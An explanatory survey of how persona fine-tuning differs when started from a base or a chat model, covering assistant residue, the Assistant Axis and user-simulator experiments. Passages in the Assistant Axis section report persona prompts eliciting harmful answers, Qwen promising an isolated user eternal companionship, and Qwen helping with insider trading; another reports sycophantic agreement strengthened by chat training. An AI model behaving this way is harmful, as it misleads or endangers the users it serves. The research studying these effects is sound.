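# Fine-tuning a persona from a base model or from a chat model: how much of the assistant remains

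## Base models, chat models and the meaning of a residual assistant prior

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Developers can train such a model to speak and act by default as a particular character, or persona, such as a sarcastic helper, a game villain or an ordinary member of the public. This training, called persona fine-tuning, starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved set of model weights. Developers can often choose between two checkpoints, a base model and a chat model. The base model has learned only to continue text. The chat model is the same base model after further training to be an assistant like ChatGPT. It is a convenient starting point because it can already hold a conversation, but it also already has a character, and some of that character may survive the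 new training.

### From base model to chat model

To make a base model, the developer first pretrains a network on a huge corpus of books, web pages, code and forum threads, adjusting the weights so that the network gives more probability to the token that comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the base model to an author. Predicting the next line of a forum argument requires some model of the people arguing, so the network learns to write in a great many voices.

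A base model does not reliably reply to a prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, answers in two sentences and stops.

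A prompt can close part of this gap. Marks and colleagues recall an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant ahead of the user's question, so that the likeliest continuation was one more helpful answer. Developers now change the weights as well. The usual order is the one in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which covers the training of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models:

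- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict example responses to example prompts, by minimising the average of −log p(response | prompt).
- Preference optimisation, for instance direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses and strengthens those that score well; where the rewards are "verifiable", a fixed rule does the scoring.

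Lambert associates the preference stage above all with style, and credits it with the warm, engaging manner that people now expect of chatbots.

A chat model also needs a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* stresses that chat models still only continue a sequence of tokens. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message. Templates can differ even between models with the same base model. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, both trained from Mistral-7B, use different markers, and each would perform far worse with the other's. In a chat model, the marker that opens a reply is itself a cue for the assistant, so training a new persona under the same template has to make that marker cue the new persona instead.

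### Persona fine-tuning

Papers in this area use "persona" loosely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's texts. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona. Instructing a model to talk like a pirate can produce a character for one conversation, while persona fine-tuning aims to make the character the default without an instruction.

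Training a persona into a chat model can use the same methods that made the chat model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained eleven personas into each of three small chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. For each persona they wrote about ten first-person statements of character. A larger teacher model answered prompts while following those statements, the smaller model answered the same prompts without them, and DPO then trained the smaller model to prefer the teacher's answers. The resulting model wrote 12,000 reflections on itself and conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refuses in a single line. The sarcastic version supposes the user plans to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic version mentions rivers carving stone, but neither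 helps with the purchase. The researchers wanted to change the model's manner while keeping its refusals.

Like many others, they trained LoRA adapters rather than the whole network. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* writes each adapted weight matrix as W′ = W + γBA, where W is the original matrix, which never changes, γ is a constant, and B and A are matrices that together have far fewer parameters than W. Thinking Machines found that an adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but falls behind once the data exceed its capacity. If W comes from a chat model, the sum still contains everything chat training did to W, and the adapter can only counteract it. This does not settle how the model will behave, and full fine-tuning starts from the same W and may not move it far either.

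### What counts as residue

The residual assistant prior is the tendency towards assistant behaviour that a persona-tuned model keeps from its starting checkpoint. "Prior" has a loose probabilistic sense here, meaning what the model was already likely to do before it was trained on the persona data. Researchers cannot observe this tendency directly, so they have to infer it from indirect signs.

The most visible sign of a residual assistant prior is a stock phrase such as "as an AI language model", which a word search can find. Style residue is subtler: the model stays in its role but writes as an assistant would, with complete, orderly, obliging answers. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes something similar in chat models that play human users, whose utterances have an "agent voice" and look reasonable individually but much too alike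 as a set. Detecting style residue requires some idea of how the character ought to write. Reversion happens during a conversation, when a model that began in persona returns to behaving as an assistant after a hostile question or a plea for help.

A model can show some of these signs without the others. If a developer deletes every "as an AI" from the training data, the resulting model may never produce the phrase but still write in the style of a customer support agent.

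Whether a phrase counts as residue depends on the persona, because some personas are AI assistants with a particular manner. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* traces character training at Anthropic to Claude 3, the company's first model to include it in fine-tuning. One of the personas of Maiya and colleagues is a nonchalant Llama that, when asked for its biography, calls itself an artificial intelligence and expands its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Because this character is an AI, "I'm a language model" wouldn't count as residue if it said it.

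For a human or fictional character, the same line is a failure. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests how well models keep to a role, includes a game villain whose specification bans all talk of prompts and safety rules. Saying "My safety rules say" is a clear breach, and so is giving up villainy to become the player's adviser. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a real example. A Qwen-2.5 model told to act paranoid added the note "As an AI, I'm not actually experiencing paranoia", and its answers often ended by urging the user to seek professional help. This model was only prompted, and the versions trained to act paranoid dropped the disclaimers, so the example doesn't show that such leaks survive training. The paper calls the prompted model "base", which seems to mean "before our fine-tuning", since refusals and disclaimers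 of this kind point to a chat model. This usage is common and makes the literature easy to misread.

Some cases are mixed. A ship's computer in a science fiction story may well mention that it is a machine, but it should not mention its training data.

### Where an assistant phrase can come from

Suppose a persona-tuned model playing a medieval innkeeper says it is an AI language model. The obvious explanation is that the starting checkpoint's chat training made this statement likely, and persona training did not reduce its probability enough.

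Assistant-like behavior may instead come from the persona training data, since chat models write much of it. If a teacher model includes disclaimers in the dialogues it writes for an innkeeper persona, any student trained on those dialogues will learn to add disclaimers too, whatever checkpoint it started from.

"Residual assistant prior" may also refer to what a base model learned from assistant text in its pretraining corpus. Marks and colleagues count real and fictional AI systems among the characters that a base model learns to imitate. Some developers add assistant-style text on purpose. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe mixing instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning into a late, 100-billion-token phase of base training. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) already called the practice increasingly common in *Instruction Following without Instruction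 Tuning*. They had no guarantee that Llama-2-7B was free of such data, so they also ran their experiments on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not intentionally included any.

Of these sources, only the starting checkpoint depends on the choice between base and chat. Contaminated persona data or a contaminated corpus could put the phrase into both models. The sources are not always independent, however. In the recipe of Maiya and colleagues, the model being trained generates part of its own data, so changing the starting checkpoint would also change the data.

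*The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines a direction in the internal activity of chat models that corresponds to their default assistant character. The direction was taken from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Steering the matching base models along it tended to make them complete openings like "My job is to" as helpful human types. The paper suggests that the association with being an AI arrives later, in chat training. If so, a helpful tone is weaker evidence that a persona was fine-tuned from a chat model than a claim to be an AI is.

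Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B only on poems written on request, and the resulting model also followed unrelated instructions. Its answers won about 23% of comparisons with those of an instruction-tuned Llama, as rated by a judge model, against 2.4% for the original base model. Adding three hand-written rules to the base model gave a similar score. The rules gradually raise the chance of stopping, penalise repetition, and shift the probabilities of 15 words. A persona trained from a base model can therefore pick up assistant habits without inheriting them from a chat model.

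### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a residue could arise. Suppose that, when a user asks a model about its feelings, the chat model opens with "As an AI language model" with probability 0.90, and the base model does so with probability 0.02. Persona training then lowers the log-odds of this opening by 4 in both models. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so this divides the odds by e⁴, or about 55.

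| | Chat start | Base start |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds before training | 2.20 | −3.89 |
| Log-odds after training | −1.80 | −7.89 |
| Probability after training | 0.14 | 0.0004 |

The persona fine-tuned from the chat model still produces the phrase in about one in seven answers, compared with fewer than one in 2,000 for the persona fine-tuned from the base model.

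But the equal shift is an important simplification, because fine-tuning pushes the stock phrase down harder in the chat model than in the base model. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, shows that the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's raw output scores is the predicted probability minus the target. When the training text begins differently, the target for the stock phrase is 0, so the downward push equals the phrase's current probability. That probability is 0.90 in the chat model and 0.02 in the base model, so the push is 45 times as hard in the chat model. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, reach a related result by rewriting supervised fine-tuning as a form of reinforcement learning. The rewritten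 gradient includes a factor of one over the probability of the target text, so it grows very large when the model gives that text a low probability.

We can apply Ren's rule to the invented example by treating the opening as a single yes-or-no choice, whose log-odds fall at a rate equal to the phrase's current probability. The amount of training that takes the chat model from 0.90 to 0.14 then takes the base model only from 0.02 to about 0.017. This leaves the chat model about eight times as likely as the base model to open with the phrase, compared with nearly 400 times under the equal shift, and enough further training almost eliminates the gap.

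Cross-entropy training removes the assistant's behavior only on the inputs it affects. In Ren's account, the effect of one training example on another input depends on how similarly the network processes the two. When a network that reads handwritten digits learns from a 4, its predictions for a 9 change noticeably and its predictions for a 0 hardly at all. Persona data full of small talk might likewise remove the stock phrase from small talk and leave it nearly untouched in answers about tax law. Situations far from the persona data are therefore the natural place to look for any residue.

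### The comparison that would isolate the effect

The size of the residue in a real model cannot be worked out by arithmetic, but an experiment could measure it. The same persona would be trained twice within one model family, once from the base model and once from the chat model, with the same data, chat template and training budget. Any extra assistant behaviour in the version trained from the chat model would then be an effect of the starting checkpoint.

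The training data must exist before either run begins, or each model will write its own. Both runs must use the same template because its turn markers can themselves elicit assistant behavior. An equal training budget can still put the base model at a disadvantage, since it may have to learn turn-taking and the persona from the same examples, and could play the character worse for that reason alone. The experiment should therefore also check how well each model learned the role.

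Not every model has public checkpoints from before and after chat training. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no public base version. The OLMo and Apertus projects publish checkpoints from each stage of chat training, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses them to track changes from stage to stage. Researchers could also fine-tune a persona from the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to find out which stage contributes most to the residual assistant prior.

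Few studies come close to this design. Maiya and colleagues started all their personas from chat models, so they had no base-model counterparts to compare. The closest study is *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), in which Naous, Laban and colleagues trained both base and instruction-tuned Llama checkpoints to play the human user.

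## How base and chat checkpoints differ before any persona is trained

A developer who trains a persona into a chat model inherits whatever chat training did to the base model. Researchers can measure some of these changes by comparing the base and chat checkpoints before any persona training. Comparisons of the networks' internal activity mostly find that the two models are alike, but their default behaviour differs more.

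### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* maps where the assistant lies among the characters a chat model can play. The researchers used the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as gamer, consultant, oracle and hive, and had another model write five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each. They combined every prompt with 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role.

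A judge model sorted the responses into full performances, partial ones in which the model still identified as an AI, and failures, which the researchers dropped. For the remaining responses, they recorded the network's activity at a middle layer as a long list of numbers for each token. They averaged these lists separately over each role's full and partial performances to get role vectors, which numbered between 377 and 463 per model.

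The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The first direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Roles fell along it in much the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When the models answered the same questions as themselves rather than in a role, their average activity was almost at the consultants' end of this direction. On the other leading directions, it was well inside the range of the roles.

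The axis itself comes from a subtraction:

axis = (mean activity of the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors from full performances)

At the middle layer, the direction found by subtraction has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The researchers recommend using subtraction for other models because the first component may not represent the assistant in all of them.

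They also tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding multiples of it to a model's activations as it wrote. They picked 50 roles near the assistant end of the axis, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models tended to accept the role but still call themselves language models. Qwen, playing a debugger, gave its name as Qwen and its maker as Tongyi Lab. When steered somewhat away from the assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. When steered further, it called itself C-17 and prayed to the god of the code.

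All of these roles came from prompts, but they suggest that a trained persona whose job resembles the assistant's, such as a lawyer, may be more likely to keep the AI identity than a ghost.

### What the base model already has

The researchers repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, recording its activity on responses that the chat model had written. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. The two models' vectors for the same role were nearly identical, with similarities above 0.99, and the default assistant was again at one end of the first component.

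This evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because the base model was only processing text that the chat model had already written. The two checkpoints represent a ghost or a consultant in nearly the same way when they process the same text, but we can't infer from this which character the base model would write by itself.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama towards the assistant. The helpful humans who appeared were often therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers had a religious purpose. When the text opened with "I would describe myself as", the speakers also became friendlier and kinder. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious. Someone who trains a persona from a base model therefore also starts with a helpful professional in the network,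 but as one of many available characters.

Other traits form early too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. A persona vector is the model's average activity when it writes with a trait, minus the average when it writes with the opposite trait. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character in the third person and had the model continue the text. They added the resulting vector to the activity of a model answering neutral prompts, and a judge model scored how much more of the trait appeared.

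Usable vectors existed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They were rough, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to their final versions, and humour had barely emerged even by the end. Yet vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in Apertus-8B. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the rudeness vector, and DPO then weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets a persona and later training changes how strongly it is expressed. However, they studied only four traits, and the helpful assistant was not among them.

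*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads, which move information between tokens, in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Some heads carry an opinion stated in the prompt into the answer. The ten strongest early ones in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Selecting the heads that are strongest in the chat model somewhat exaggerates the difference, and the slope across early heads was a more modest 1.33. Heads that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed. On this evidence, a persona trained from the base model would start with a weaker tendency to agree with the user, but it would still have one.

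*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares how personas affect the answers of base and chat models from several families. The effects generally kept their direction after chat training, but some changed much more in strength than others. A model could become more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to one particular attribute.

### How firmly the assistant is in place

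*The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. Part of the evidence is that models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when the prompt assigned a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question alone.

Ordinary conversation can also move a model away from the assistant. The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each type of topic, with other AI models playing the users. The models' activity stayed within the assistant's range during coding and writing help, but drifted far away from the assistant along the axis when the simulated users talked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own awareness. All three models drifted, whichever of three AI models played the user. In one example, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it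 would be with them forever. Keeping activity from falling below a set level on the axis made replies in such conversations more cautious. In separate tests, it cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without reducing benchmark performance.

Where a reply fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model close to the assistant, and could also return it there after it had drifted. In one conversation, Qwen began as an information broker who helps with insider trading. After several requests for practical explanations, its activity returned to the assistant's range. It then refused in half of the samples to explain how to get a fake passport, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

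A loosely held assistant persona may be easier to replace, but its replacement may not be stable. Qwen's broker persona was held even more loosely than its assistant persona, and a few practical questions were enough to undo it. The researchers measured only standard releases, so this work doesn't show whether a trained persona would hold better. They leave the effect of character training on a model's position to future research.

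### Differences in default behaviour

Internal similarity is compatible with very different habits. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, compared the stages of OLMo-3-7B on 1,652 situations in which people wanted advice. They sorted the replies into five personas:

- A Healer comforts the person and supports their ability to decide.
- A Stoic challenges them constructively.
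- A Technician gives neutral, practical help.
- An Enabler comforts them in a way that bypasses their judgement or accepts unsupported claims.
- A Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

The base model took the Healer persona in about a quarter of its replies, and the finished chat model did so in about three quarters. Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning. All three judge models that Kumar and colleagues used showed an increase, but only one showed a decline in the overall variety of personas. The base model had a wider range of personas, but agreement with the persona of the human reply was low at every stage. For a developer who wants a blunt or gloomy character, the chat model is still a more distant starting point than the base model.

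Chat models also adapt less to the way a user writes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares replies to the same requests written in Standard American English and in other varieties and registers. Its convergence ratio is 1 if the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 if the replies do not differ at all. The ratio excludes wording copied from the request, so a model cannot raise its score by repetition.

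OLMo-2-7B lost about two thirds of its tendency to match British spelling between the base model and the end of DPO. The drop for informal language is harder to measure because the base model's score depends heavily on the prompt format. It scored 0.413 with a chat template but only 0.023 in another comparison in the paper. With the template held constant, the preference stage reduced matching of informal language in all ten model families that Kou and colleagues followed, and of British spelling in nine. The models still gave more formal replies to formal requests.

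After DPO, OLMo-2-7B still had some ability to write in African American English. When asked to, it used the variety's features at 57% of their authentic rate, compared with only about 1% in its default replies. Fine-tuning a persona who speaks that variety would mainly have to make an existing ability the default.

A third kind of narrowing affects random choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether a model's repeated choices match a target distribution. It measures error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. Base models were already unreliable, and chat training increased the error by an average of 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. This could matter for a persona meant to reproduce the range of answers a varied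 group of people would give.

Three of these measurements follow OLMo models from stage to stage:

| Measurement | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healer replies, OLMo-3-7B (Kumar and colleagues) | 26.9% | 70.2% | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Matching of British spelling, OLMo-2-7B (Kou and colleagues) | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| Sampling error, OLMo-2 (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |

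Most of the reassuring manner appears during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while spelling and sampling continue to change substantially during DPO. A developer who starts from an SFT checkpoint to avoid the effects of preference training would therefore still get most of the reassuring manner.

Base and chat checkpoints also differ in vocabulary. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) asked both versions of Qwen3-1.7B open questions, such as what fascinates it. "Philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's answers and 34% of the chat model's, and "experience" appeared in 15% and 35%. They read this as chat training amplifying a way of talking the base model already had, but they acknowledge a serious confound, which is that some of the difference may come from the prompt format. The base model produced gibberish with the chat template,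 so they gave it plain prompts and used the template only for the chat model.

Chat models also differed in the vocabulary they tended to use. In response to similar questions, Gemma-2-2B included an AI disclaimer in 35 of 36 answers, while Llama-3.1-8B tended to use words about science and the capabilities of AI. A search for "as an AI language model" would find Gemma's disclaimers but not Qwen's frequent references to consciousness and existence. Qwen also gave the disclaimer in 87.5% of answers when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked directly about the model's identity or feelings. They did not report a corresponding rate for the base model.

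### Token-by-token comparisons

Older work compares the two checkpoints one token at a time. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had chat models answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model chose. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

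On average, 77.7% of token positions were unshifted. Only 5% to 7% were shifted in each of three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, two based on Llama 2 and one on Mistral. The shifted tokens were often words such as "However", "sorry" and "Remember", which introduce qualifications, refusals and closing reminders. Words that carried the factual answer were mostly unshifted. The base and chat models differed most near the start of a response.

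Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that chat training is "superficial", meaning it mainly teaches the style of an assistant. They also wrote a prompt with three example answers in that style. With this prompt alone, some base models matched or beat their chat versions in the researchers' evaluation.

The small share of shifted tokens can understate how much the two models' answers would differ, because the base model was always given the chat model's own words as context. In a 200-token answer with 5% shifted positions, the base model would probably have chosen a different token at ten positions, and the first of these can change everything that follows. Once an answer begins "As an AI", even a base model may well continue with "language model". Persona training might then need to change only a few token choices, many of them near the beginning of a reply, but missing one could lead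 the model to produce the whole assistant phrase.

Several later studies build on this method. *Nudging* (2024) applies it to larger models, including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and finds that base and chat models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. It uses that pattern to insert a few tokens from a chat model into a base model's answer, so that the base model continues like an assistant. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looks at reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and compares the whole probability distribution at each position, not just the rank of one token.

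*The Imitation Game* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on reasoning and mathematics tasks. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the base model's predictions at 5.5% of positions, many of them instruction and description words such as "requested" and "allowed". GRPO changed the predictions much less. These results add to the evidence that supervised fine-tuning transfers the surface habits of its examples, though neither concerns a conversational assistant.

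### Personality subnetworks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, found a hint that personas are easier to extract from a chat model than from a base model. If chat training fixed one character firmly in the network, other characters should be harder to extract. They extract a persona without training the model, by removing weights that seem unimportant for that persona and keeping the rest, which they call a subnetwork.

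In the basic version, the researchers run examples of a persona through the network and score each weight as

score = |weight| × average size of the input that the weight receives

The method keeps the highest-scoring weights for each output of a layer and sets the others to zero. A contrastive version compares two opposed personas, such as one that seeks wealth and one that rejects it, and assigns each important weight to the persona for which it matters more.

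Ye and colleagues tested whether the wealth-seeking subnetwork in Llama 2 13B identified answers typical of that persona. The chat model scored 0.5 to 5 percentage points higher than the base model under all four variants of the method. With one contrastive variant, accuracy was 70.5% for the chat model and 66.0% for the base model. They suggest that instruction tuning stabilises formatting and helpfulness but leaves the pathways behind different personas largely intact.

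The result covers only one trait in one model, and a chat model may simply be better at answering test questions. All eight scores are multiples of half a point, which would fit a test of 200 questions. If the test was that size, even the largest gap is only about one standard error, treating the two results as independent. The experiment gives no sign that this persona is harder to bring out in the chat model, but it is weak evidence that the chat model is better for finding a persona.

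### From starting differences to trained personas

These measurements don't show how much of a difference survives fine-tuning, and a later result from Kumar and colleagues suggests that some differences may not. They trained the finished OLMo-3-7B chat model on human advice and measured variety by the effective number of personas, which is 1 if every reply has the same persona and 5 if all five are equally common. Training raised this number from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, depending on the training format, compared with 4.08 for the human replies.

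Fine-tuning removed the chat model's narrow range, at least by this measure, but it did not produce good copies of the human advisers. When the human reply was Stoic, between 57% and 68% of the trained models' replies were Doomer. The researchers did not repeat this training from the base checkpoint, so it is unclear how much of the large difference in reassurance between the two starting models would remain after training.

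## Experiments that train the same role from both starting points

Naous and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama to play the human user of a chatbot, starting from both base and chat checkpoints.

The user's role suits this comparison because any assistant habits that survive training are easy to notice. Users ask questions rather than answer them, and their messages are often short, careless or incomplete. Developers use models trained for this role, known as user simulators, to test assistants in long conversations without recruiting people.

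### Training a model to play the user

The training conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and ChatGPT. Many of its 478,498 English conversations were near-copies, and one prompt template appeared in 81,196 of them. The researchers removed the near-copies and split the rest by user, so that no user's conversations appeared in both the training and test sets. This left 343,951 conversations for training.

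GPT-4o then summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out the details. The researchers call this summary the intent. In early trials, a simulator given no intent was hard to direct towards a task, while one given all the details just repeated them.

The researchers trained the model to predict the user's messages, rather than the assistant's replies as in ordinary chat training. Given the intent and the conversation so far, the model learned to write the user's next message, or to produce a special token where the real user stopped. A conversation with K user messages gave K + 1 training examples, for a total of just over a million. The researchers updated all of the model's weights, without LoRA adapters.

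Four user models started from the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, one from each. The two trained from base models became UserLM-8b and UserLM-1b. Microsoft's *UserLM-8b model card* confirms that the released 8B model started from the base version.

The study gives only one result for each starting point and size, so it does not show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

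### Six measures of a simulated user

The four models took six tests:

- **First-turn diversity** compares the words in 2,000 opening messages. A higher score means that the openings are more varied.
- **Overlap with the intent** is the share of words, ignoring very common ones, that the simulated user's messages have in common with the intent. Real users score low, because they put the request in their own words and reveal it gradually.
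- **Ending the conversation** checks whether the model stops where the real user did. The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's endings that were correct and R is the share of real endings that it found. The test conversations came from PRISM, a separate dataset that the researchers did not train on.
- **Human-likeness** is the average probability that Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, gives to a message being human. It covers 2,000 opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens.
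- **Role adherence** tests whether the model stays a user when the assistant needs help. The user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks for the answer. The model fails if its next message names one or two of the choices.
- **Intent adherence** tests whether the user can be distracted. The assistant cannot answer the user's question and suggests a different topic, and GPT-4o judges whether the simulated user holds to the original request.

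The table compares the trained models with real users and with the chat version of Llama 3 8B, which the researchers only prompted to act as a user.

| Measure | Prompted 8B chat model | 8B, chat start | 8B, base start | 1B, chat start | 1B, base start | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-turn diversity | 81.3 | 89.0 | 94.6 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with intent (lower is better) | 24.0 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
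| Ending the conversation (F1) | 3.5 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 45.2 | 56.8 | – |
| Human-likeness | 0.2 | 56.5 | 80.2 | 53.8 | 79.0 | 90.2 |
| Role adherence | 63.3 | 95.5 | 94.0 | 91.1 | 91.3 | – |
| Intent adherence | 78.1 | 97.8 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 93.6 | – |

Models that were only prompted to play a user did so poorly, even though the prompt asked for occasional typos and for requests spread over several messages. None of the four prompted models scored above 4% on human-likeness. GPT-4o was the worst at staying in role and answered its own question 61% of the time, compared with 20% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Naous and colleagues conclude that a stronger assistant is not necessarily better at simulating users.

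They also had UserLM-8b play the user while GPT-4o worked on 65 coding and mathematics tasks, with ten conversations per task. GPT-4o scored 57.4 with UserLM-8b and 74.6 when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. UserLM-8b varied its pace more, repeated itself and often added demands that were not in the task, such as a name for the function. The researchers had to stop it from opening with words like "I" or "Here", discard messages longer than 25 words, block it from ending the conversation and filter out verbatim repeats. They did not run the chat-start version in this experiment, so the results compare a trained user model with a prompted one and do not show whether the starting checkpoint matters.

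### Style residue without extra reversion

The models trained from a base model did better on the first four measures at both sizes. The largest gap was in human-likeness, about 24 points at 8B and 25 at 1B. The chat-start models also shared about three times as many words with the intent as the base-start models did. Both differences seem to come from the assistant's style remaining after fine-tuning.

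The adherence tests gave different results. The 8B chat-start model answered its own question in 4.6% of cases and the base-start model in 6.1%, while the two 1B models were nearly equal. The chat start did 3 to 4 points better on intent adherence. Naous and colleagues describe the two starts as similar on both tests.

With prompting alone, the chat model failed the role test 37% of the time. Fine-tuning closed nearly all of the gap between it and the model trained from the base model. The same training raised its human-likeness score from almost zero, but only to 56.5. In this experiment, starting from the chat model still affected the model's style after training but did not make it more likely to revert to the assistant.

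One possible reason is that whether to ask or answer is a single decision, and almost every training example pushes it in the same direction. A writing style depends on many small choices of wording, punctuation and length, and the training data may correct some of them only weakly.

The chat start's small advantage in adherence is weak evidence that the starting checkpoint matters. With 2,000 questions per model, the 1.5-point gap in role adherence is about two standard errors. The gap in intent adherence is too large to be sampling noise, but different training data can produce an equally large one. USP-8b, another user simulator that started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, was trained on a different set of conversations. It scored 98.1 on role adherence and 97.6 on intent adherence, about 4 and 3 points above UserLM-8b, which started from the same model. Its human-likeness score was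 77.7, close to those of the other two base-start models and far above those of both chat-start models. The starting checkpoint therefore seems a more likely cause of the style gap than of the adherence gap.

Chat training teaches a model to follow written instructions closely, and both intent adherence and overlap with the intent may reflect this tendency. Following instructions closely could help the simulated user keep to its goal, but could also lead it to copy the goal's wording.

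The role test is a narrow measure of reversion because it lasts for one exchange, in which the assistant only asks politely for help. A real user might well reply with a guess, so some failures may not be assistant behaviour. A model would also pass if it gave a long, helpful explanation without naming a choice. Harder attempts to make a persona break character come later.

In the chat template, the simulated user writes after the marker for a user's turn, but a persona such as an innkeeper usually writes after the marker for the assistant's turn, which chat training has tied to the assistant. An innkeeper trained from a chat model could therefore revert to the assistant more often than these simulated users did.

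### The perplexity gap

Naous and colleagues also measured how well each model predicts what real users write. They used perplexity, defined as

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | everything before it))

where the sum runs over the N tokens of the test text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

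On PRISM, the chat-start models had perplexities of 18.45 at 1B and 27.25 at 8B. These figures need a matching test condition, because giving the models the intent improves every score. The researchers very probably did provide it. Without the intent, the 1B base-start model's perplexity was 18.58, which is slightly worse than 18.45, yet they report that the base start won at both sizes. With the intent, it was 10.33. On that reading, the full comparison is:

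| Perplexity on PRISM, with the intent | 1B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model before training | 53.54 | 40.86 |
| User model from the base start | 10.33 | 7.42 |
| Chat model before training | 20.80 | 36.29 |
| User model from the chat start | 18.45 | 27.25 |

Before training, the chat models were better than the base models at predicting what users write. Training then cut the base models' perplexity by more than 80%, but the chat models' by only 11% and 25%. Naous and colleagues suggest that chat models have learned from a great deal of synthetic text that is unlike users' writing, while base models start closer to ordinary human writing.

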